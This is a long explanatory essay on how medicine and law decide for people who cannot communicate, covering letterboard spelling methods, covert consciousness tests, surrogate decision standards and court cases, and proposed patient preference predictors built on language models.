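In newer methods, such as the *rapid prompting method* and *spelling to communicate*, a helper holds up a board of letters and gives prompts while the person points, but does not touch the person. Practitioners say this makes these methods quite different from facilitated communication. Critics reply that the helper can still give cues by moving the board, gesturing or speaking.

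*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) is the best-known evidence in defence of letterboards. Nine nonspeaking autistic people aged 14 to 26, all with more than two years' practice, wore glasses that tracked their gaze. An assistant read them a text, asked up to 24 questions and held up the board. On average, 94% of the letters they pointed to were correct for the word they were spelling, and they typically took about a second between letters. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead.

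Jaswal and colleagues argue that nobody could pick up subtle cues to one of 26 letters so quickly and with so few mistakes. Like fluent typists, the participants also paused before starting a new word and were faster on common pairs of letters, such as N then T, than on rare ones.

The gaze data make it unlikely that participants simply held out a finger while the assistant moved the right letter underneath it. But the pauses and the fast letter pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the assistant also knows English. If she were choosing the letters, she would probably pause between words and speed up on common pairs too. The study also relied on general findings about reaction times and did not measure how fast cues can pass between a participant and an assistant who have practised together. The assistant knew every question, and sometimes said a word aloud before the participant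 had finished spelling it.

A masked test would have dealt with most of these doubts. Jaswal and colleagues did not run one because, they argued, nonspeaking people have had little practice at giving others new information, and a strange test could make them anxious. These are good reasons to design the test carefully, but weaker reasons to skip it, particularly with people who can apparently answer open questions about their lives on demand. The participant could practise first, in a familiar room with a familiar helper, and describe an outing the helper did not attend instead of a picture.

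Other research in defence of assisted typing also does not establish who wrote the text. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) examined the older, hand-supported method and found traces of both the typist's and the helper's style, but could not determine who had supplied the content. Jaswal's 2024 study used a reaction-time task to look for signs of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people, and the Jaswal Lab's *Jaswal et al. (2024)* states that the study was not meant to authenticate any method of communication.

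The dispute became more political in 2026. In January the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several supporters of assisted spelling to the federal autism committee, including two nonspeaking people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in April the committee issued a resolution with wording from one of them, surnamed Bonker. In June the National Autism Center (2026) published a position statement that treated the letterboard methods as discredited techniques under new names. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association had already advised its members in 2018 against facilitated communication and rapid prompting.

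*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, July 2026) reports finding no study able to establish who writes letterboard messages. It advises people to stop using the methods until someone has run such a study. Jaswal objected that the review's criteria excluded eye-tracking and other standard techniques, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a January commentary by Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), had called for more research but not for more masked tests. David Amaral, the journal editor who commissioned that commentary, thinks the methods may help some autistic people, especially those who go on to type independently, and that masked tests with enough people could help identify them.

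Amaral's position on the research seems right. The lack of a good test does not prove that every letterboard message comes from the helper, and the gaze data give some reason to investigate further. But The Transmitter describes a study with both masked and unmasked tests that found no evidence of authentic communication. The study covered only one man and his mother, and it was never published in a journal because she withdrew her consent. Until better results exist, a letterboard message is a poor basis for a decision about someone's home, medicine or family. *Safeguarding the communication rights of minimally- or non-speaking people* (Hemsley, Beals and colleagues, 2025) recommends that when a method fails a test of authorship, professionals offer the person an effective communication aid instead, so that the person still has a way to communicate.

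### When a language model writes the message

A communication aid that uses a language model can turn a glance, three letters or a noisy brain signal into a polished sentence. The model could write an equally polished sentence with no input from the person, so the polish is not evidence that the person meant it. A model trained on a man's old emails will sound like him even when he contributes nothing, so a familiar style is not evidence either.

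The masked test can check a device as well as a helper, provided that the person has information that the device and everyone nearby lack. Suppose a woman sees one of four pictures, picked at random and hidden from her carer and the device's camera, and then uses the device to say what she saw. If the device is guessing, it should be right in about three trials out of 12, and would get nine or more right in only about one in 2,500 sets of 12 trials.

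A developer could also imitate the different-picture trials by giving the model misleading context. If the woman has just seen a glass of juice and the device's records show that she usually asks for tea, a device that reports tea is relying on its records. Feeding the device someone else's signals, or random ones, would also show whether its messages become vague or stay just as definite.

Passing such a test with pictures would not validate everything the device writes. The woman might supply the word "juice" herself while the model adds that she is happy in her care home. The test has to cover the kind of message that people will act on, and the device should mark which words came from her.

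### People who are conscious but cannot respond

After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes, sleep and wake, yet never respond to anything a doctor asks. Doctors used to call this a *vegetative state* and assume that the person was unaware. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put a 23-year-old woman in this condition into a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced activity in the same brain regions as in healthy volunteers.

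Doctors call this condition *cognitive motor dissociation*, or covert consciousness. They also test for it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can be done at the bedside. The tests involve repeated commands over several minutes, so a single burst of brain activity is not enough to pass.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) had brain activity that showed them following the commands. About half of those 60 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The patients were not a random sample, and the rate ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, so 25% is a rough estimate of how common this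 dissociation is.

The tests miss many conscious people. Among 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 38% passed a brain test. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed an fMRI test, later recovered enough to communicate, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unconscious, and Hawkins argues that doctors should presume consciousness and consider pain relief whatever the result.

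More recent work shows that some tests also detect command-following when no commands were given. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands. Seven gave a positive result for at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three gave one for 14% to 23%. Among patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, those three gave false positives for 12% to 27%. Repeating a test produced more false positives. When one positive run was enough to count, one analysis flagged 14% of patients after a single run and 63% after seven.

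One of the three analyses went wrong because it treated overlapping measurements from the same command as independent. Correcting this lowered its false-positive rate in new patients from 23% to under 1%, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

Gorenshtein and colleagues did not examine fMRI, and their results do not show how many of the 60 patients in the six-centre study were false positives. The results do suggest another possible reason why the centres' rates differed so much. In the six-centre study, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than by chance, which could reflect missed cases, false alarms or patients drifting in and out of awareness. Before a hospital tells a family that someone is conscious, it should know how often its exact procedure produces a positive result when no command is given.

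Researchers are also trying tests that require less of the patient. *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* (2025) looked for signs that two injured teenagers were processing the meaning of a story as they listened. The test does not require them to remember an instruction or keep up a task, but it gives them no way to reply. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) used video to detect when patients responded to commands with facial movements too small for doctors to see. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026) reviews a method that measures blood oxygen in the brain with light. In the largest study of command-following with this method, 7 of 50 patients with no outward sign of awareness passed.

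### What a yes or no can settle

A patient who can imagine two different things on request can use them to answer questions. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues asked one man to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around familiar places for the other. His brain activity matched the right answer to five of six questions about his own life, such as his father's name. It is sensible to start with facts that the family can confirm, because this shows whether the answers come from the patient before anyone asks something only he can know, such as whether he is in pain.

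If each answer has a five in six chance of being right and the errors are independent, asking a question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to about 93%. But each answer takes minutes of concentration, and these patients tire easily and their attention comes and goes, so the third answer may be less reliable than the first.

Even a reliable "yes" does not establish decision-making capacity, which requires a person to understand and weigh a decision as well as communicate it. Suppose a woman answers yes when a doctor asks whether she wants treatment to stop. She may understand that she would die, or she may think the doctor means her painful physiotherapy. She can't ask what would happen next, propose something else or explain her answer. Further yes-or-no questions could rule out some misunderstandings, but only those the doctor thinks of. Hawkins concludes that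 few of these patients are likely to be able to give informed consent this way.

A patient needs far less understanding to say whether she is in pain or would like the radio on than to make larger decisions, and a nurse can act on her answer and ask again the next day. Her answers could also help whoever makes those larger decisions for her, since many surrogates say that a patient's current state of mind affects what they think the patient would choose.

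## How do medicine and law decide for people who cannot?

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when an important decision comes up. On psychiatric wards the figure is about 40 to 45%. To decide for these patients, doctors and courts usually try four standards in order, moving to the next only when they lack the evidence to apply the one before.

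| Standard | Question to answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present choice | What does the patient decide now? | An assessment that she can understand, weigh and communicate this decision |
| Advance directive | What did she decide earlier about this situation? | A document or clear statement, made while she had capacity, that fits the present circumstances |
| Substituted judgment | What would she choose now if she had capacity? | Her values, past choices and remarks, usually as relatives remember them |
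| Best interests | What is best for her overall? | Her prognosis, pain, pleasures and relationships, and whatever anyone can tell about her likes |

An *advance directive* is a statement a person makes, while she has capacity, about her care after she loses it. She can name a surrogate or give instructions, such as refusing a ventilator if she becomes permanently unconscious. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, argued that a directive is itself a decision, not just unusually good evidence of what she would choose. If a man has refused blood transfusions in writing, it does not matter that nearly everyone of his age and background would accept one.

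But many people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the question. The surrogate must then work out what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that substituted judgment, like a directive, is based on respect for the patient's autonomy. The best interests standard is based instead on a duty to do the patient good. Surrogates turn to it when they know little about the patient, so in practice it has often meant asking what a reasonable person would want, though the idea of what is best for someone doesn't require such an impersonal test.

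### How much proof a court needs

Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in 1975. Brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, and her father asked the courts for authority to stop her ventilator. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that if she could wake for a moment and understand her condition, she would have the right to refuse the ventilator, and that she should not lose this right just because she could not speak. The court allowed her family to judge whether she would have used that right. According to The Harvard Crimson, the ruling meant that doctors and hospital ethics committees could act together with a family without going to court.

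Quinlan's friends recalled her saying that she would not want machines to keep her alive. The court gave these remarks little weight because she had made them casually, about other people's illnesses, and it relied on her family's judgement instead. Experts had believed that she could not survive without the ventilator, but she kept breathing after doctors withdrew it and lived until 1985.

A car crash in Missouri left Nancy Cruzan in a vegetative state in 1983, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. Cruzan had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally, but Missouri's highest court thought this evidence too unreliable. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a state could require "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes and did not have to accept her family's view instead. Former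 colleagues then recalled similar conversations, a local judge accepted their accounts, and Cruzan died that December after doctors removed the tube.

The majority defended Missouri's rule by arguing that if a court wrongly keeps a patient alive, new evidence or a new treatment may still turn up, but if it wrongly lets her die, nobody can correct the mistake. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that both mistakes are irrevocable for the patient, since she can't get back the years she spends in a condition she would have refused. Brennan's point seems correct, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are equally bad. A demanding standard of proof keeps alive some people who would have refused treatment, and a lenient one lets some people die who would have accepted it, so the choice of standard depends partly on which of these seems worse.

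Massachusetts was more lenient. *In the Matter of Spring* (1979), a Massachusetts Appeals Court case, concerned a man with irreversible dementia who needed dialysis but was otherwise in fairly good physical health. His wife and son believed he would want to stop dialysis, although this would kill him, and the trial judge agreed. Under Missouri's rule, their opinion alone would not have been enough.

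### Substituted judgment for a man who never had capacity

Unlike Quinlan, Cruzan and Spring, Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about medical treatment. *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?* describes him as a man of 67 with a mental age of about two years and eight months, who could not communicate in words and had lived in state institutions since 1923. In April 1976 doctors found that he had acute leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50% chance of remission, which would typically last between two and 13 months. Without chemotherapy he would probably die within weeks or months, but with little pain.

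Most people in that position accept chemotherapy. The highest court in Massachusetts nevertheless upheld an order to withhold it, and Saikewicz died that September. In its full 1977 opinion, the court said that a judge should make the decision Saikewicz would have made if he were competent, while taking into account that he was not and never would be. Other patients can bear the nausea because they know what it is for. Saikewicz would have felt the fear and discomfort without understanding why strangers were making him sick, and staff would probably have had to restrain him.

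The court justified this approach by arguing that people who lack competence should have the same right to refuse treatment as competent people, because their dignity is worth as much. But it is hard to see whose decision the judge was supposed to reconstruct. A Saikewicz who could weigh months of life against the side effects of chemotherapy would have had a different mind and probably a different life, and nothing the real man had said or done could show what that man would choose.

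The doctrine's history makes it look even stranger to apply substituted judgment to people who never had capacity. *Tipping the Scales* (2016) traces the doctrine to the English law of lunacy. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the Lord Chancellor allowed payments to relatives from a lunatic's estate because the man would probably have made them if he were sane. English law distinguished lunatics, who had lost their reason, from "idiots", who had never had it, and a judge could at least ask what a lunatic had been like before.

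In 1981, New York's highest court refused to follow Massachusetts. John Storar was a 52-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability and terminal bladder cancer, and his mother wanted to stop the blood transfusions that he disliked. The court thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent, and quoted an expert who had compared this to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court treated him as it would a young child and ruled that the transfusions should have continued.

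Doctors objected to *Saikewicz* for another reason. In *The Saikewicz Decision* (online edition, 2021), Arnold Relman, then editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, read the ruling as requiring judges to settle life-and-death questions that families and physicians had traditionally settled. This objection is about who should decide, so it would apply equally if judges used the best interests standard.

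The facts that persuaded the Massachusetts court were still good reasons. A patient is harmed by fear he cannot understand, and a judge can count that harm under the best interests standard without imagining what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent. The standard can also take account of individual tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who can't follow a complex medical choice but deeply values painting or dancing, which one treatment would allow and another would not. A surrogate who asks what matters to this patient is doing something very like substituted judgment, except that the surrogate may overrule her if something she values would destroy the other things she cares about. An infant, or an adult with more severe brain damage, may have no point of view of this kind for a surrogate to reconstruct.

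### England and the United Nations

English law combines the last two standards. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity and does not treat an unwise choice as proof that she lacks it. If she refuses a treatment in advance, in a valid document that fits the situation, doctors must obey. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be signed and witnessed, and it lapses if she later does something clearly inconsistent with it. In other cases, people must act in her best interests, but to determine these they must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for her. They must also help her take part in the decision as far as she can.

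A 2015 court case shows how much the wishes of someone without capacity can count. A 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness had a badly infected leg and would probably die soon without an amputation, which he refused. The judge found that he lacked the capacity to decide, but visited him in hospital and concluded that the operation was not in his best interests. His chances of survival alone would have justified amputation, but he was fiercely independent, and surgeons would have had to operate against wishes he had held consistently.

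The United Nations' 2006 disability convention goes further. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that this rules out deciding for disabled adults by an objective standard of best interests. The committee said states should help people make their own decisions. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after significant efforts, the decision should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

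In practice, this means that staff who think a woman should move to a quieter ward would have to show that her reactions suggest she wants to, not just argue that quiet is good for people like her. But some people's wishes conflict. A man with severe anorexia may want both to live and to eat nothing. The psychiatrist George Szmukler argues that someone must then decide whether the man's will, meaning his deeper commitments, should prevail over his present preference. A woman with dementia who asks every evening to go home may be thinking of a house her family sold years ago. Whoever interprets her request as a wish for company or safety has considerable power over her, and could bring in a view of her best interests without admitting it.

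The committee's standard also offers little help when a person shows no discernible will. When they joined the convention, Canada and Australia formally declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

### How accurately do surrogates predict?

Substituted judgment assumes that a surrogate can work out what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test this by asking people who still have capacity what treatment they would want in a hypothetical medical scenario, and separately asking their surrogates to predict their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed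 her wishes with them.

Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the surrogates closed only about a third of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction. Even this may overstate their skill, because if 68% of patients in a study refused a treatment, someone who knew nothing about the individual patients could match the surrogates' accuracy by always predicting refusal.

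Later work has not found a reliable remedy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites accuracy figures from 54% to 68% and reports that doctors do worse than relatives. It also cites a trial in which giving surrogates information about the patient's prognosis and guided exercises to clarify her values did not make their predictions more accurate. These results have led some researchers to propose using algorithms to help predict what patients would want.

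Some surrogates do not try to predict what the patient would choose. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years, and five said they had decided by the patient's best interests. Many of the others thought the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision.

Surrogates' own values also influence their decisions. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) showed Americans short descriptions of an unconscious 85-year-old and asked whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. They randomly varied the patient's sex, health and advance directive. When the patient had been unsure what to choose, respondents tended to recommend what they would want for themselves.

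The same team published a larger experiment in October 2026, with nearly 6,000 respondents. *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Pieters, 2026) reports how often respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment.

| Patient's advance directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
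| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

The directives made a large difference, but respondents still recommended against treatment 59% of the time when a patient with dementia had asked for it in writing. They went against requests for comfort care in only 7.6% of cases. People who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) notes that the descriptions left out the severity of the dementia, the patient's earlier quality of life and the chance of survival. Respondents had to guess at these, and may have assumed the worst about dementia. They were also deciding for a stranger, so the experiment does not show how often people would override a relative's directive.

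Relying on one's own preferences can sometimes work. A wife who has agreed with her husband about most things for 40 years may predict his choice quite well by asking herself what she would want. The method fails when their preferences differ, and if he never told her about the difference, she has no way to notice it.

### How stable are the preferences themselves?

Patients' own preferences change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time. A 2014 review led by the physician Catherine Auriemma found that preferences were more stable among hospital patients and the seriously ill than among healthier older people, and more stable among those who had already planned their care. A directive written at 50 by someone in good health may therefore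 need more checking than one written last month by someone already living with the illness.

If 70% is roughly right, a patient's own answer from a few years ago predicts her answer today about as well as her surrogate does. The two figures come from different studies with different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that surrogates make some of their errors because patients' own answers are inconsistent. This inconsistency also makes it unclear which answer a surrogate should try to match. A patient's answer may change because she has learned something, as when a woman who thought life in a wheelchair would be unbearable changes her mind after a year in one, or only because she slept badly.

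Some patients care less about accurate predictions of their choices than these studies assume. In *Older patients and intensive care*, a 2026 survey, 73.1% of older patients said they would prefer to leave decisions about life-sustaining measures to someone else, and they named doctors and relatives equally often. A surrogate who chooses a treatment such a patient would have declined may still be respecting her wish to have someone else decide.

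The people treating a patient may not know what the patient wants, even when the patient has a clear and current preference. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. For some patients, better record-keeping might do more than any improvement in prediction to bring care closer to their wishes.

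### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik used to visit a woman named Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed to Firlik one of the happiest people he had known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her case in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion* and imagined that Margo, while she still had capacity, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

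Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, in realizing the things one values. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, Margo's earlier interest in not ending her life with dementia would still be hers, although she no longer understands it. Dworkin also thought she had lost the capacity for autonomy, which is the ability to act out of genuine preference, character or conviction, so the decisions she made while she had it keep their authority.

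Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied that a surrogate has to decide what happens to the patient from now on. The patient now wants her sandwiches and her paints, and letting her die would do nothing for her past. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes someone's psychology so much that she becomes a different person, in which case Margo's directive would be one person's instruction to let another die. The second argument depends on a disputed theory of personal identity. The first does not, but its defenders have to explain why people should keep promises to the dead or respect their wills, since those practices also serve interests that nobody now feels.

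The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that autonomy matters but disagrees with Dworkin about when it ends. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, such as their family or helping others, although they are too confused to act on these values without help. Jaworska argues that a person who can still value things keeps her authority over her own life, and that the surrogate's job is to help her act on her values. Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, requires even less than the ability to value things. She argues that anyone who can make choices and exercise a will has a claim to control their own experience, because such control is part of the point of autonomy.

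On Jaworska's view, a surrogate would need to know whether Margo values painting or merely likes it. The difference might show in whether she is ashamed of a bad picture or wants other people to have her pictures, but these signs are hard to read in someone whose memory lasts a few minutes. Jaworska's other argument applies in either case. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a life that has otherwise gone well, whereas Margo would lose everything she still has if she died. This seems right for a contented patient with a curable illness. But some people may write directives precisely to prevent a contented old age with dementia, and they would lose the power to do so if surrogates followed this argument.

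*Advance Directives* proposes that surrogates avoid choosing between autonomy and welfare by asking which of the patient's wishes are authentic, meaning those she is not alienated from. In Margo's case, someone must still judge how she would regard her earlier wishes or her present ones, and she cannot confirm either judgement.

### A real conflict between a directive and a patient

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. While she still had capacity, the woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than a place in a nursing home for people with dementia, and that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said she wanted to die, and at other times said it was not yet bad enough. The doctor consulted the family and two independent doctors, then put a sedative in the woman's coffee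 without telling her. When the doctor began to give the fatal drug, the woman tried to get up, and her relatives held her while the doctor gave the rest.

A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand in 2020. It held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer express a wish, if the case meets the other legal conditions, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of relief. Doctors must also watch for words or behaviour suggesting that the patient's situation is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

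Unlike Margo, this woman was often distressed, so her present welfare did not clearly conflict with her earlier written request. But the request did conflict with her words "not yet". On Dworkin's view those words had no authority if she no longer understood what she was postponing, but on Shiffrin's they might have been decisive. The hidden sedative made the case harder to judge, because it reduced her ability to object when an objection would have mattered most. Nobody could ask her whether her attempt to get up was a reflex or a refusal.

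American law does not allow such cases in this form. *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (Gilbert, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois have recently legalised medical aid in dying, but that this does little for anyone hoping to avoid late-stage dementia. The laws require a patient to have capacity when she asks for aid, and people with late-stage dementia have lost it.

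### Infants and the harm threshold

A newborn has never had values from which a surrogate could reconstruct a choice. Under the usual principle for such children, as described in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026), doctors and parents should do whatever would best promote the child's welfare and health and avoid harm. They judge this from the prognosis, signs of pain or comfort, and what is known about other children with the same condition. They also consider the burden of imposing a treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a treatment that is beneficial in theory may not be worth pursuing if an older child would have to be physically restrained repeatedly to receive it. The court said something similar about Saikewicz.

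Parents normally decide for their child, but they may not make a choice that is expected to cause the child serious harm. In *Custody of a Minor* (1978), the parents of a young Massachusetts boy with leukaemia had stopped giving him chemotherapy that offered a substantial chance of a cure. The state's highest court ordered treatment to continue. The court had applied substituted judgment in *Saikewicz* less than a year earlier, but it said that for a young child this test was essentially the same as best interests.

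Most parents would fail the best interests standard if it were taken literally. A couple with three children can't always do what is best for each child, and a doctor would not go to court because parents chose a slightly less effective antibiotic that was easier to give. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema therefore argued in 2004 that the state should intervene only above a *harm threshold*, when the parents' decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm that intervention is likely to prevent. Courts regularly order blood transfusions for the young children of Jehovah's Witnesses on grounds that would meet this test.

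English judges have declined to adopt the harm threshold. Charlie Gard was a baby with a rare and severe genetic disease. In 2017 his parents wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment, and they argued that a court could stop them only if the plan would cause him significant harm. The Court of Appeal ruled that the test was his best interests, and doctors withdrew his ventilator that July. The choice of test matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because a judge applying best interests may replace the parents' view of the child's interests with one that seems only somewhat better, whereas a harm threshold would let their view stand unless it was clearly dangerous.

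### Which standards can apply to an animal?

No animal can make a competent choice about surgery or write a directive, and none has a competent past self whose values a surrogate could consult. A judge could still ask, as in *Saikewicz*, what a horse would choose if it were competent but knew that it would remain a horse. The objection from the New York case is stronger here, because a competent Saikewicz would still have been a man, while a horse that could weigh an operation against its remaining years would be unlike any real horse.

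The best interests standard can apply to animals, as it does to infants, but not by asking what a "reasonable person" would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that theories of what makes a life go well usually assume an ordinary adult and need adjusting for people with severe impairments, and the same is true for animals. The decision has to rest instead on evidence about the species and the individual, such as injuries, signs of pain, what the animal chooses and how hard it works for it. The point about understanding also applies to animals. A dog on chemotherapy can't know that the sickness may give it another year, so a vet should give the sickness more weight than an oncologist would for a patient who had agreed to it.

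The UN committee's standard fits animals fairly well, because it requires only some sign of what an individual wants. Shiffrin's minimal form of autonomy also seems to include any creature that can control its experience by choosing. A carer could let a cat choose where to sleep and whom to sit with. But the committee designed its standard to stop other people from overruling disabled adults for their own good, and animals sometimes need overruling. A pony that eats as much spring grass as it wants can develop laminitis, a painful and sometimes fatal disease of the feet.

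England's Animal Welfare Act 2006 resembles a harm threshold. It forbids unnecessary suffering and requires owners to take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs, but unlike a surrogate or parent, an owner does not have to put the animal's interests ahead of their own. A farmer may lawfully kill a lame hen because treating it would cost more than the hen is worth to them, but if parents refused for the same reason a simple operation that would save their baby, a court would overrule them.

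## Can an algorithm predict what a patient would have chosen?

When relatives predict which treatment a patient would choose, they are wrong about a third of the time. David Wendler, one of the researchers who measured this, suggested with colleagues in 2007 that a computer might do better. In 2014, Wendler and Annette Rid published a full proposal for what they called a patient preference predictor. *Preference predictor* is now the general name for an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

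### From a survey to a digital twin

Rid and Wendler's predictor would begin with a large survey. People who can still make their own medical decisions would say what they would want in various medical situations and report details such as their age, sex, religion, education, health and general values. A statistical model would then identify which characteristics go with which choices. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. The model would use the answers of thousands of similar people to estimate whether she would accept intensive care.

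Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for this estimate. It could be one more thing for doctors and relatives to discuss. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) describe a survey of 1,169 people. If a car accident left them unable to decide, 78.9% wanted a predictor to play a part, and 15.2% did not.

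A population predictor gives the same answer for everyone with the same characteristics. Rid and Wendler later co-wrote *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more personal version. It introduces the idea with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women of her age and background might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

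The personalised predictor would be a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers would *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on a smaller collection of text by or about the patient. This could include her emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of her conversations with doctors. It could also include any answers she had given to questionnaires, or her choices in a game that made her trade one medical outcome against another. If there were few such records, her relatives could answer questions about her. Developers could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

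Doctors and relatives could question a patient's "digital psychological twin". It would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences were. Its use would be voluntary, and people would still make the decision.

### How accurate are predictors?

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of a preference predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss people from a European survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data. A second used information that a hospital would probably have in its records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained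 each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

The best accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for a sample of this size would be roughly 68.5% to 72.7%. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

How good a score of 70.6% is depends on how the participants' answers were divided. If they split evenly, always guessing the same answer would score 50%, and the model would have closed 41% of the gap between that and a perfect score. If 65% of participants gave the same answer, always guessing it would score 65%, and the model would have closed only 16% of the remaining gap. If 70% did, the model would barely have improved on that guess. The model also beat the partners, but always guessing the most common answer might have beaten them too.

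The third model was personalised only in that it used more of each person's survey answers. It did not use anyone's emails, so the result is weak evidence about the digital twin. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a race towards increasingly complex models, driven by the assumption that more data will make them more accurate. The demographic model's success against the partners is one reason to question that assumption.

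Tests of language models have been smaller or more artificial. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent as their proxy for five decisions about resuscitation. The scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives in dispute. Participants and agents agreed on 86.7% of decisions, or 65 out of 75 if everyone completed all five. The 95% interval would be about 77% to 93% if the decisions were independent, but it should be wider because each person made several.

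Each participant also described their preferences just before each decision, and few incapacitated patients will have left anything so recent and relevant. The scenarios may also have made prediction easier. If most participants chose resuscitation for the infection and refused it near death, a program that knew nothing about them could have scored well by always predicting those choices.

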